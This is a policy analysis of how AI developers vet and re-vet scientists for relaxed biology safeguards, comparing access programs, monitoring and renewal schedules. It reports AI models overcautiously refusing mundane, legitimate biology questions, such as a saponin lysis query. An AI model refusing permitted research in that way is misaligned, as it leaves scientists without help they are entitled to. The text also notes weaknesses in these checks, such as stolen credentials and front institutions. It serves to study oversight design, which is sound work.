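# One-time credential checks and continuous evaluation for elevated AI access

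## How scientists get elevated AI access and what is checked

Elevated access means that an AI developer lets approved people or organizations use a model with some of its safeguards relaxed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both offer it to biologists. Their ordinary models block some biology questions because the answers could help somebody build a weapon. A scientist who passes a check gets answers to more of those questions. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its family of life sciences models, in April 2026, and Anthropic announced its Life Sciences Verification Program that September, so nobody can yet know how approved users behave two or three years after approval.

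A credential check describes a person only on the day of the check. People later change jobs and projects, and occasionally someone changes for the worse. Governments have the same problem with security clearances. The United States used to reinvestigate clearance holders every several years, but has replaced this with continuous vetting, which keeps looking for new information about them. AI developers could do something similar, require people to reapply periodically, or rely on a single check. The choice depends on how quickly a check becomes outdated, whether any available signal identifies the people who have become a risk, and how much privacy researchers would lose.

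### Why general-release models block some biology

A developer can block a biology question by training the model to refuse it, by running a classifier (a separate program that reads the exchange and cuts it off when the content looks dangerous), or both. Training alone doesn't prevent every hazardous answer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this OpenAI model, without its usual external safeguards, occasionally gave potentially hazardous material, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations.

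The same testers use an evaluation called BioTIER, which sorts biology prompts into benign, dual-use and high-risk. SecureBio holds that a highly capable model should answer the benign prompts and refuse the high-risk ones. The best-performing models correctly refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. No rule that simple works for the dual-use prompts, which include a good deal of serious biology.

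Dual-use research is legitimate research whose methods or results someone could also use to cause harm. For example, a virologist might want to know which mutations would let a virus evade the antibodies that current vaccines produce. Vaccine designers need the answer to update the vaccine, but an attacker would want it too and might phrase the question in the same words. A classifier that uses only the text must either block both people or let both through. If it blocks them, the virologist is a false positive, a trustworthy person whom the system has flagged as suspicious.

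Developers accept some of these false positives because models have become useful for the practical side of biology. People learn much of their laboratory skill at the bench and rarely write it down, which makes it a plausible bottleneck for anyone trying to make a weapon without training. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, describes several tests aimed at this bottleneck. For one test, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols they had used in their own labs, altered any that came from publications, and planted subtle execution errors. The model then had to work out what had gone wrong. Based on its biology tests as a whole, OpenAI classed the model as "High" in biological and chemical capability, below the level it calls "Critical".

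The companies know that their safeguards can hinder legitimate research. In a help page on its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create a lot of friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic told scientists in August 2026 that its Fable models block professional biology queries because of dual-use risk, which left biologists with its Opus-class models. Someone who pays for the best available model and studies viral evolution, for example, would reasonably find this annoying.

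Elevated access addresses the problem by using information about the person. In its special access program, OpenAI lets its models give more detailed answers in dual-use areas while still blocking answers associated with weaponization. It went further with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although the model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully enable a biological weapon. OpenAI also chose not to run automated monitors that block the model's unsafe answers in real time. It describes the access structure as the "primary safeguard", so vetting has to prevent misuse that classifiers guard against for the general public.

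GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the model available to approved scientists, scored 63.2% on OpenAI's test of wet-lab problems drawn from protocols in actual use, compared with 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. It also fell well short of the threshold OpenAI had set for designing DNA sequences, which was to beat a freely available design program 80% of the time. These results suggest that much of the benefit of approval in the 5.5 generation was fewer refusals, and that the model itself was only moderately better at biology.

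### What a check can establish

A check can establish who somebody is (identity), where they work (affiliation), what they want the model for (purpose) and whether the developer can rely on them not to misuse it (trustworthiness). These are worth separating because they change at very different speeds, though people tend to use the word "vetted" for all four.

A person's identity hardly changes after a passport check, but someone else can start using their account. When it announced a new monitoring system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic reported that some of the attempted misuse it had seen involved the theft of business customers' credentials, which is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior. A stolen password can make an identity check worthless in minutes, and repeating the check a year later wouldn't help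 much because the rightful account holder would pass it again.

Affiliation changes on a definite date, such as when a postdoc's contract ends or a company lets a scientist go. The employer knows immediately, but the AI developer finds out only if someone tells it. How often the developer rechecks affiliation therefore matters less than whether the employer has a duty to report the change and does so.

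A user's purpose can change from one prompt to the next, usually for innocent reasons. A lab approved to engineer a harmless virus to deliver gene therapy may find, a few months later, that its most interesting question is how a dangerous relative of that virus enters cells. Its application was honest but no longer describes the work. Developers can, however, see purpose fairly directly in how a model is used. Usage monitoring, the automated or human examination of what an approved user asks a model and what it answers, can show that the user has moved away from the approved topic, even when it cannot show why.

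Trustworthiness is the hardest quality to check. For most people it probably stays stable for years, but a grievance, a debt or pressure from someone else could change it within weeks, and some people were never trustworthy but have no record that shows it. No document certifies that someone will not become what security specialists call a malicious insider, a person who deliberately misuses legitimate access. A check therefore has to rely on proxies, such as a clean record, an employer willing to vouch for the person, or an institution with a working system for reporting misconduct. A developer can verify all of these correctly and still misjudge the person.

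Repeating a check helps only with what the check covers. A yearly confirmation that Dr. X still works at University Y detects an outdated affiliation, but it provides almost no evidence about whether Dr. X has become dangerous.

### Checking once, on a schedule or continuously

In a one-time check, the developer verifies an applicant's identity, affiliation or purpose when granting access and does not plan to repeat the check. During GPT-Rosalind's preview period, for example, applicants filled in a form about their organization and then, according to OpenAI's *Request access*, completed a brief verification step with a government ID and some basic business information. OpenAI set no date for checking the ID again.

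Under scheduled renewal, access expires after a fixed period unless the holder passes verification again. The standard grant in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program works this way, with a period of one year. One advantage over a one-time check is that forgotten accounts close instead of staying open indefinitely. This helps even if renewal involves only a short form and a quick review.

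Continuous evaluation means reassessing a person's trustworthiness as new information comes in, either between scheduled checks or instead of them. Some of what OpenAI does after approving a GPT-Rosalind customer fits this definition. It tries to watch for security concerns the customer hasn't resolved, failures to maintain access controls, and material changes in the approved use or in who uses the model. Any of these could lead OpenAI to ask questions, restrict access or withdraw it.

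Most of that watching concerns an organization rather than individuals, who are the subject of continuous evaluation in the government's sense. Usage monitoring also differs from continuous evaluation, because it supplies only one stream of information. A company could read every prompt a scientist writes without learning that the scientist had been arrested or dismissed. The existing programs combine parts of all these approaches in different proportions.

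### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic began with case-by-case exceptions and later set up a formal program. When Anthropic (2026) invited applications for rare disease research grants in July, it told applicants that projects that ran into its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Some weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company had set up an access program with the US government to let scientists use the advanced biology capabilities of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, and expected to open enrollment soon. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic announced on September 17, 2026, appears to be the result.

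Reports of the launch describe a standard grant, which covers a whole team and needs renewal every year, and a high-risk grant, which covers a single project and needs renewal every six months. In both cases, Anthropic ties access to the use the applicant declared. It monitors that use after the fact instead of blocking answers as they appear, keeps the data for 30 days, and sends flags to an administrator at the user's institution.

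The other checks depend on access being tied to a declared use. A reviewer can't tell much from a question about viral transmissibility alone. The question is ordinary if the team declared a project on transmissibility, but somebody should probably ask about it if the declared project was on crop yields. The declaration could also make renewal more than a formality, since Anthropic can compare what a team said it would do with what it now wants to do. The high-risk grant covers a single project, which is easier to compare with its description than the combined work of a team. The reasons for setting the intervals at a year and six months belong with the case for scheduled renewal.

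Monitoring after the fact spares scientists the interruptions that drove them to apply for elevated access, but a harmful answer has already reached the user by the time anyone looks at it. Monitoring can stop a second harmful answer, and knowing that someone may look could deter a careful person from asking for the first. Neither monitoring nor the renewal date makes any difference if a user needs only one crucial piece of help and gets it on the first day.

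Because of the 30-day limit, a reviewer deciding on a yearly renewal would seem to have only the last month of conversations to read, plus any recorded flags from earlier ones. The limit protects ordinary users but makes gradual changes in a project hard to see. Anthropic is separately building a system for business customers that stores monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, which has its own consequences for privacy.

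Sending flags to the institution's administrator seems sensible in most cases. The administrator can find out in one phone call that a strange-looking series of questions belongs to an approved vaccine project, which Anthropic's staff might never be able to tell from the text. This works less well when the administrator is a friend of the user, has a grant that depends on the project, or is too busy to look into it.

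Anthropic sorts users by risk in cybersecurity too. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three access tiers for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work and get advanced cyber capabilities with fewer blocking classifiers. The reasoning is the same as in biology, because finding a software vulnerability helps both those who want to fix it and those who want to exploit it.

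### OpenAI's biology programs

OpenAI has several routes to less restricted use of its models for biology, and their names are easy to confuse. The special access program is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. An institution asks its account representative for an application, and OpenAI then considers its biosafety controls, security controls and intended use. OpenAI says it continues to monitor closely for abuse, but it doesn't describe how or give a renewal period.

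A second route covers OpenAI's mainline models, and its published terms are much more detailed. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to have a verifiable identity, a verifiable affiliation, authority to apply on the organization's behalf, and a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission. OpenAI therefore checks three of the four things that a check can establish and relies on the customer for the fourth, trustworthiness. The customer must vouch that it has channels for reporting misconduct, a named person who handles insider threats and oversees access to the program, and basic insider-risk controls. OpenAI's examples of such controls include background checks where appropriate and periodic access reviews.

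Those periodic access reviews come close to a scheduled recheck of individual users, but the customer carries them out and OpenAI sets no interval. A conscientious pharmaceutical company might review its list of users every quarter while another waits until an audit is due, and an outsider couldn't tell which was which.

The same terms require customers to tell OpenAI if any material information in their application changes, and failing to do so is a material breach. Customers must also report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time during the access period and make continued access depend on them. It can also suspend or end access at its sole discretion. In effect, this is a one-time check plus a power to check again whenever OpenAI sees a reason to. The arrangement should work well for honest changes, such as a new project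 or a departing employee, but catching deliberate misuse depends on the institution noticing it, because an insider who misuses access won't report it.

GPT-Rosalind has the strictest entry conditions of the three. OpenAI at first limited access to qualified business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). On September 11 it took the model out of preview and opened it to eligible organizations worldwide. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper governance and safety oversight, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. Before granting access to the 5.5 model, OpenAI reviewed the applicant's mission, the credibility of its proposed use, its governance and its ability to control access. Applicants outside government also went through business verification and compliance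 screening. Government bodies have a separate pathway for approved work such as biodefense and public-health preparedness. That pathway grew out of *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, a program OpenAI announced in May 2026.

Much of this vetting applies to institutions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an authorized member of the organization applies, completes the organizational verification and describes the research. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and authorizes activation. Someone at the organization then invites colleagues by entering their email addresses or uploading a list, and turns on the model for those approved. In these published steps, the scientist who will use the model doesn't have to show OpenAI anything. Their organization decides whether they have a legitimate need and must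 remove them when that need ends.

OpenAI now has two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organization approved for Discovery must go through another review to move up to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, which makes sense if it sees vetting and monitoring as partial substitutes, so that an organization that passes a stricter review needs less monitoring afterwards. Anthropic's program, by contrast, requires renewal sooner for riskier work. If trust does decay over time, Anthropic's approach looks safer for the most dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI relies most on the entry check where an outdated one would do the most damage.

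On October 15, OpenAI announced a separate route for academic labs, called sponsored access, in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The principal investigator (the scientist who runs the lab) or a designated lab lead applies. The plan is open to labs at US universities and has its own eligibility and verification requirements. It doesn't include access through OpenAI's programming interface, which would let the lab build the model into its own software. OpenAI warns that one lab's approval does not cover people in every department just because they have a university email address. The principal investigator also controls who in the lab can use the model, which is a bigger job than in a company because students and postdocs come and go so often.

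Even for approved users, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 should refuse to help with biological weaponization, and it keeps the cybersecurity restrictions of the ordinary GPT-5.5, including refusals to help deploy malware or steal credentials. After approval, OpenAI looks for misuse using automated classifiers, account-level or organization-level indicators, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It compares activity with the approved purpose, much as Anthropic does. If something looks wrong, OpenAI can add monitoring, ask for information, narrow the access, require the customer to fix a security problem, or revoke access.

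OpenAI states no renewal period for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in the system card or in its current instructions for institutions. A business contract presumably expires, but renewing it is a commercial matter and need not involve reviewing anyone again. OpenAI has promised eligible organizations the latest Rosalind models as they come out, so a review that weighed an applicant against one model's abilities may end up supporting access to a stronger one, even if the applicant hasn't changed. The tests listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) include a screen for how coronaviruses enter cells, which was not among those for the 5.5 model. The separate approval for the Research tier limits this problem but doesn't remove it for organizations already in that tier.

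The table compares the programs' terms. "Undisclosed" means that OpenAI's published description of the program does not specify that term. The table omits the academic plan, which has separate requirements.

| Program | Entry check | Renewal | Monitoring | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program (terms as reported at launch) | Declared use, for a team or for a single high-risk project | Yearly for the standard grant, every six months for the high-risk grant | After the fact, without blocking; 30-day data retention; flags go to the institution's administrator | Access lapses unless the holder renews it |
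| OpenAI: special access program | Biosafety and security controls, intended use | Undisclosed | Yes, but methods undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI: trusted access for biology research | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose | Undisclosed; customer must report material changes | Customer oversees its users and reports misuse within 24 hours; OpenAI's own methods undisclosed | OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion |
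| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for institutions | Mission, use case, governance and access controls; business verification outside government | Undisclosed | Classifiers, account and organization indicators, customer information, some specialist review; no real-time blocking by automated monitors | OpenAI can narrow, restrict or revoke access, or require fixes |

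## The case for checking credentials once

A developer could check each applicant carefully, approve the good ones and rely on their employers from then on. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. An entry check keeps out impostors and people with no scientific need for the model.
2. Malicious scientists are very rare among those who pass, so further checks would find hardly any.
3. Colleagues and biosafety committees (the panels that review hazardous experiments at research institutions) notice more about a scientist than a distant company can.
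4. Repeat checks burden legitimate users, who can turn to open-weight models instead. The developers of those models publish them for anyone to download, and check nobody.

If all of this is right, a developer should put its effort into the entry check and leave people alone afterwards.

Published arguments for checking credentials only once before granting elevated AI access are hard to find. The closest proposal, *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), would have scientists apply through their home institution, which would confirm their identity and role and vouch for the proposed use. The developer would keep a list of approved institutions and reject anyone on government exclusion lists, such as those for sanctions and terrorism. Scientists would make a "one-time institutional access request", and most would then work without interruption.

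However, Feldman and colleagues also want developers to screen what the model produces and to look for behavior that doesn't fit the declared research. They argue that identity checks without monitoring cannot detect gradual misuse. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) likewise pairs user credentials with continuous usage monitoring, and NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) supports access controls partly because they provide a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. These publications therefore support combining vetting at entry with continued monitoring of use, and none of them proposes vetting alone.

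### Keeping out impostors

The premise about impostors is the easiest to accept. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that a safety system that infers context from a conversation depends on what the user typed, which an attacker can invent. Anyone can claim to work on vaccines, for example. ID checks and government certificates are much harder to fake, and so are institutional affiliations, since getting a job in a vaccine lab takes years.

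It is harder to say how many bad applicants a check removes. Some of the nearest figures come from US controls on select agents, the dangerous pathogens and toxins whose possession the government regulates. Scientists who want to work with them must pass a federal background check. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) reports 192 rejections out of 31,349 applications, or about 0.6%, with 22 of those rejections overturned on appeal. The Council thought this could mean either that the check was too lenient or that employers had already weeded out unsuitable people before they applied. The figures couldn't show which explanation was right, because nobody knew how many dangerous people were in the pool to begin with. They also leave out anyone who didn't apply because they expected to fail.

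Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could get around the check by setting up a front institution, and they see the main value of their scheme in deterring lone actors. A defender of one-time checks can add that repeating the check wouldn't help much here, since a front institution with good enough paperwork to pass once will probably pass again a year later.

Developers can also limit the damage from a mistake in the entry check by keeping the most dangerous material closed even to approved users. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper behind SecureBio's refusal test, recommends opening some restricted content to verified scientists under institutional oversight. Its categories would let a developer keep content about especially dangerous agents restricted even for those scientists.

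### The 2009 advisory board and the rarity of malicious scientists

The best support for relying on employers comes from a debate about pathogens. In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the US mail infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a longtime employee of the US Army's infectious disease research institute, who died before prosecutors filed charges. The government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, how to make sure people with access to select agents were reliable.

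*Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (NSABB, 2009) advised against requiring a national personnel reliability program modeled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons work. Such programs can include psychological evaluations, polygraph tests, drug tests, credit checks, medical record reviews and ongoing monitoring by supervisors.

The board thought the insider risk was uncertain but, judging by history, probably quite small. It also found little evidence that the extra assessments could identify the dangerous people. It listed qualities it wanted in a scientist, including emotional stability and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, but found no objective way to measure some of them. A scientist with large debts might accept a bribe, for example, but people who work on select agents range from graduate students to tenured professors, and their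 finances vary so much that the board called credit checks "essentially meaningless" as an assessment of vulnerability. Psychological tests could pick up major disorders, but spotting malevolent intent looked extremely difficult at best.

The harms of a national program, by contrast, seemed fairly predictable. Talented young researchers have other options and might pick a field with less intrusive rules. Research could leave universities or the country, which would make the United States worse at developing vaccines and treatments. NSABB even worried that onerous measures could increase the insider risk by isolating these scientists from their peers. It concluded that a national program might do more harm to public health and national security than insiders would.

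The board made four recommendations for what to do instead:

- Strengthen the existing federal background check.
- Build a culture of responsibility inside institutions. For instance, managers should call an applicant's previous employers rather than rely on letters, everyone should know how to report worrying behavior, and a scientist going through a bad time should be able to step back from dangerous work without stigma.
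- Keep professional societies talking about reliability.
- Shorten the list of select agents or divide it by risk, so that the strictest rules no longer cover everything on it.

Individual institutions could still set up their own reliability programs if they saw a need. The board's later *Guidance for Enhancing Personnel Reliability and Strengthening the Culture of Responsibility* again favored good management and strong local leadership. It didn't recommend broad use of video monitoring or of a rule that two people must always be present.

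This supports the claim that employers matter more than elaborate testing, but NSABB did not endorse checking only once. Scientists already had to pass the federal check again every five years, and NSABB at first worried that somebody could become legally ineligible in between and keep access for years. Its concern eased when it learned that the FBI received automatic notice of arrests and had begun running approved names against databases about every six months. It then recommended formally adding those repeat searches to the process. The board doubted psychological tests and credit checks but still wanted simple, frequent rechecks against records. It also reached its view of the insider threat without a briefing on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, the case that prompted its review.

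Malicious insiders are probably rare, which makes them hard to find. But their rarity has to be weighed against the harm they can do, since one insider with a pathogen can kill many people. A recheck can also reveal changes that involve no malice, such as a scientist moving to a new job or starting a different project, and these are common.

The National Research Council noted that people accused or convicted in a number of major US terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. Defenders of one-time checks can reasonably reply that the same screening would probably have passed them again. That is an argument against repeating the original questions, but not against a recheck that uses new information, such as an arrest. Passing a check may also make everyone less careful. The National Research Council cites a warning from industrial psychologists that a company that starts testing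 applicants for honesty might drop its other precautions against theft and end up with more of it.

### What colleagues can see

Employers have one big advantage over AI developers because they see the person. The National Research Council reviewed research on insider threats and found that truly spontaneous acts are rare. Most people move gradually from an idea to an action and give signs along the way, which colleagues can often notice if they have had training but will probably miss otherwise. Participants at the NSABB public meeting similarly said that peers may be the first to observe a problem. Someone who shares a bench with a scientist can tell that he has become bitter or is running an unexplained side project. An AI developer across the country can't know this unless somebody tells it.

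However, this evidence concerns people who handle pathogens in shared laboratories. A scientist can question an AI model alone in an office without giving colleagues anything to notice. Feldman and colleagues accept that institutions have limited visibility into how people use a model, whereas the developer can see it directly. A biosafety committee that reviews only planned experiments would also miss any conversation that never leads to a proposed experiment.

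One answer is that anyone who wants to use dangerous information must eventually make something physical with it. Most biological design tools are of little practical use without laboratory work, and Feldman and colleagues argue that such work requires an institution or formal collaborators. If so, somebody would have a chance to notice misuse. This is a fair point about most biology, but NSABB observed that people can isolate most select agents from nature and can grow many of them from a small sample outside a laboratory. A careful insider might therefore use the employer's AI account and do the physical work elsewhere.

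Colleagues may also notice a problem and not report it. NSABB recognized that students could hesitate to report a senior scientist, and recommended telling them in advance whom to approach. Lab heads usually get their positions through research achievements, and the National Research Council found that many get no opportunity for management training. A university can fix both problems, but an AI developer that relies on the university has to find out whether it has.

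### Departures, shared accounts and delegated affiliation

Relying on the employer also assumes that the employer keeps track of who has access. The simplest failure is when someone leaves and keeps their access. A postdoc whose contract ended in March may still have a working account in June. The developer can require the employer to report departures, as OpenAI's trusted access terms arguably do. Single sign-on can make this partly automatic, because people log in to the AI service through their university account and lose access when it is closed. This is a good solution as long as the university closes the account promptly.

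Shared and stolen accounts are harder to deal with. A repeat check wouldn't expose them, and better login security would help more. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* calls for multi-factor authentication, and for some hazardous data it adds hardware keys (physical devices needed to log in) and software that looks for unusual activity. A hardware key stops most thieves but not a scientist who lends it to a friend. Detecting that requires watching how people use the account, so the case for one-time checks again depends partly on monitoring.

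Developers also verify one person's affiliation and let that person vouch for the rest of a group. Under Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), a discounted subscription for research groups, a principal investigator at a university or nonprofit institute verifies their eligibility at sign-up. According to Anthropic, this involves confirming an institutional affiliation, and most applications take no more than seven business days. The investigator can then invite postdocs, graduate students and other researchers, up to a total of 25 seats. The published steps include no separate check of the people who join.

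This plan lowers the price without relaxing any safeguards. Standard seats are free and premium seats cost $15 a month, but Anthropic still limits biologists and chemists on the plan to its Opus-class models. If an investigator adds somebody who doesn't belong in the lab, that person gets a free or discounted subscription but no special access to dangerous biology. Letting investigators decide who gets a discount therefore seems reasonable. Anthropic treats adding ineligible people to get extra discounted seats as abuse and can suspend the account, although the terms don't specify how it would find out.

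The same arrangement would be riskier for elevated access, partly because "the employer" can be one busy professor. Anthropic intends the team plan for groups whose institutions have no enterprise agreement with it, so the university may have no part in the arrangement. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) described trying to involve her university when she was the administrator of one such workspace. University policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data and what approval they would need. After 18 days she had received an automated ticket but no substantive answer.

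That is a single case, and some universities are surely quicker. But Lavinda also examined the public terms of ten programs that give academics access to AI or computing, using two separate AI-assisted passes to classify each program. Both passes found no stated duration in six of the ten. One found nothing on who was accountable for use and for added participants in five programs, and the other found nothing in seven. For Anthropic's team plan, one pass assigned responsibility to the investigator and the other found no assignment. Both classed responsibility as shared in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, the one that relaxes safeguards. This is mildly reassuring, though the two passes agreed on accountability in only six of the ten programs.

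Defenders of delegation can reply that a lab head knows the lab's members far better than Anthropic or OpenAI will. Asking every graduate student to send the developer a passport would mostly confirm what the lab head already knows. A developer can also delegate without making access automatic. For instance, members of a workspace can use OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind only if their organization also approves them.

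Delegation must give the person vouching a reason to be careful. Feldman and colleagues would let developers cut off a whole institution that repeatedly vouches for problematic users, and would have developers share lists of those they have removed. Institutions facing that penalty would probably vet people more seriously. But they would also have a reason to keep quiet about problems they discovered later, so the penalty should fall mainly on institutions that fail to report.

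### Burdens and the open-weight alternative

The last premise is that repeat checks mostly inconvenience honest people, who can go elsewhere. Bede Constantinides, who has found that leading models often refuse mundane biology questions, and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick tested open-weight models as an alternative. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), they gave one research task to two Claude models and four top-ranked open-weight models. The task was about saponin, a soap-like compound that breaks open human cells in a patient's sample so that an enzyme can destroy the human DNA. This makes any microbes in the sample easier to detect. The models had to use tools for finding and reading scientific papers to explain how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in a salty solution.

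Three of the open-weight models ran at two effort settings, so the test produced nine responses. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and Quick graded the other eight. The open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their maximum setting, compared with 75% for Claude Opus 5. DeepSeek's answer cost $0.05 and Opus 5's cost $2.15.

This small test used a single question, Quick both wrote the prompt and judged the answers, and Constantinides and Quick don't mention hiding from him which model wrote which answer. The effort settings also differed. Opus 5 ran at "high" effort, and none of the open-weight models beat it at that setting, where they scored between 60% and 75%. Still, it seems right that a scientist whose harmless question Claude refuses can get a good answer elsewhere for very little money.

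It doesn't follow that developers should check people only once. If open-weight models matched restricted models for dangerous biology, an attacker could use them instead, and the entry check would be as pointless as the recheck. Feldman and colleagues accept that open models bypass access control entirely, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists their spread among the current gaps in oversight. Any check matters only to the extent that the restricted model offers something open models don't, and that advantage gives legitimate scientists a reason to accept some paperwork to keep using it. The saponin test can't show how large the advantage is, because it used a harmless question and generally available Claude models.

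The burden also depends on the check. NSABB was worried about polygraphs, medical records and psychological evaluations, which are burdensome for someone who wants to study plague. Feldman and colleagues say that a single access request adds little to the approvals researchers already need for grants and laboratory work, and a short form once a year wouldn't add much more. Constantinides and Quick complained about refusals in the middle of their work, which elevated access is supposed to reduce. A scientist who no longer gets those refusals seems unlikely to switch models over an annual form, but might well switch if renewal took two months and suspended access in the meantime.

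## The case for renewing access on a schedule

The main reason for an AI developer to impose the small burden of a short annual form is that people leave jobs and finish projects all the time, and often nobody tells the developer.

An expiry date can end outdated access even when everyone forgets to revoke it. Suppose a virologist with elevated access leaves her university and nobody closes her account. Her access will still lapse, because she probably won't reapply, and if she does, her old university shouldn't confirm that she works there. Nobody has to suspect her of anything, which is useful because nearly everyone with an outdated approval will be innocent.

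An outdated approval carries a small risk even when the reason it is outdated is innocent, such as a virologist changing jobs. The move doesn't make her dangerous, but the developer approved her partly because she had colleagues, a biosafety committee and an employer willing to vouch for her, and she has now left all of them. Her old login is also a good target for theft, since she may never notice someone else using it. A large program could have thousands of outdated approvals.

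Ordinary changes are common in dangerous biology. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates US work with select agents, had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024. That year it approved 794 amendments that added, removed or modified a "work objective", the registered description of what a scientist is doing with a pathogen, an average of more than three per institution. It also approved 46 changes of responsible official, the person who answers to the government for an institution's compliance. If AI customers are similar, about one in five will replace its contact person in a given year, and the new contact may not know that reporting departures is part of the job. Renewal gives the developer a chance to find out whether the new contact knows this.

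Scheduled renewal also places little burden on the people it covers. They know the date in advance, and everybody gets the same questions, so nobody has reason to feel singled out. Between renewals, the developer doesn't need to collect arrest records or ask employers for informal reports about them. It can still monitor usage, but scheduled renewal doesn't depend on that.

Renewal also helps keep a developer from relying on an old review to grant access to a stronger model. For instance, the developer can check whether the evidence that justified access to Claude Mythos 5.1 is good enough for the successor described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

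### How many approvals are out of date

A simple model shows how the number of outdated approvals depends on the interval. Suppose that approvals lapse in fact at a constant rate of λ a year, because the holder leaves or the project ends. The developer rechecks each approval every T years, always notices a lapse, and gives the place to a new user. An approval that was valid at the last check has lapsed by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of approvals that are stale:

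average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

If renewal dates fall evenly through the year, this is also the share that is stale on any given day. When λT is small, the share is close to λT/2, because a lapse happens on average halfway between two checks.

For illustration, take a program with 10,000 users and λ = 0.2, so that roughly a fifth of approvals lapse each year.

| How the developer learns of a lapse | Average stale share | Stale approvals |
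|---|---|---|
| Renewal every six months | 4.8% | about 480 |
| Renewal every year | 9.4% | about 940 |
| Renewal every three years | 24.8% | about 2,480 |
| Employers report every departure within a week | 0.4% | about 38 |

The last row is calculated differently. About 2,000 people leave each year, and each approval stays open for one week after the person leaves, so about 38 approvals (2,000/52) are stale at any time. Any realistic renewal schedule would leave more. Even if the developer made all 10,000 people renew every month, about 80 approvals would be stale.

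Employer reporting handles most departures quickly, but scheduled renewal is still useful for removing the approvals that employers fail to report. If employers reported only 90% of departures and approvals had no expiry dates, the other 10% would add about 200 stale approvals every year, and nothing would ever remove them. Yearly renewal would hold the total at around 130.

The constant rate is the least realistic part of the model, because postdoc contracts and grants end on dates known from the start. A developer could make access expire after a year or at the end of the contract, whichever comes first. This would remove many stale approvals without extra checks.

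The rate also depends on what the developer is checking. People probably change projects more often than jobs. If the approved purpose changed about once a year (λ = 1), 37% of approvals would have an outdated purpose under yearly renewal and 21% under renewal every six months. Asking users to report project changes as they happen therefore seems even more important than asking employers to report departures.

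### How often a check is worth its cost

More frequent renewal always reduces the number of stale approvals in this model, so some cost has to set the limit. Let c be the cost of one check, including the user's time, and let h be the expected harm from leaving one approval stale for a year. Each user then costs c/T a year in checks and about hλT/2 a year in harm:

yearly cost per user ≈ c/T + hλT/2

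The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + hλ/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T* = √(2c/(λh))

With c = $50, λ = 0.2 and h = $500, T* is one year. Checks and harm then each cost $50 per user a year. Renewing every six months or every two years would raise the total from $100 to $125, so a developer that gets the interval somewhat wrong doesn't lose much. The approximation is fairly accurate here, since the exact formula for the stale share gives an optimum of about 13 months.

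Because of the square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than the harm or the cost of a check. Harm would have to be four times as great before the developer should check twice as often. If a more thorough form cost $90 of a scientist's time instead of $50, the best interval would be about 16 months.

Nobody knows h, because a developer can't measure either the probability that a stale approval contributes to a disaster or the damage that disaster would do. An expected harm of $500 could stand for a one-in-a-million chance each year of contributing to a disaster costing $500 million. If the disaster cost $50 billion, with the same probability, h would be $50,000 and the best interval would be about five weeks. The formula is still helpful for comparing users, since a developer might reasonably judge that one project is several times riskier than another without knowing how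 risky either is.

### Why frequent renewal does little against hidden malice

In the model so far, a check always detects a change. This is roughly true when someone leaves a job, since the employer can confirm it in a minute, but far from true when a scientist has secretly decided to hurt people.

Suppose that each check detects a change with probability p, independently of earlier checks. A change at a random moment waits T/2 years on average for the next check. It takes 1/p checks on average to detect it, and each one after the first takes another T years. The average time before detection is therefore

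T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

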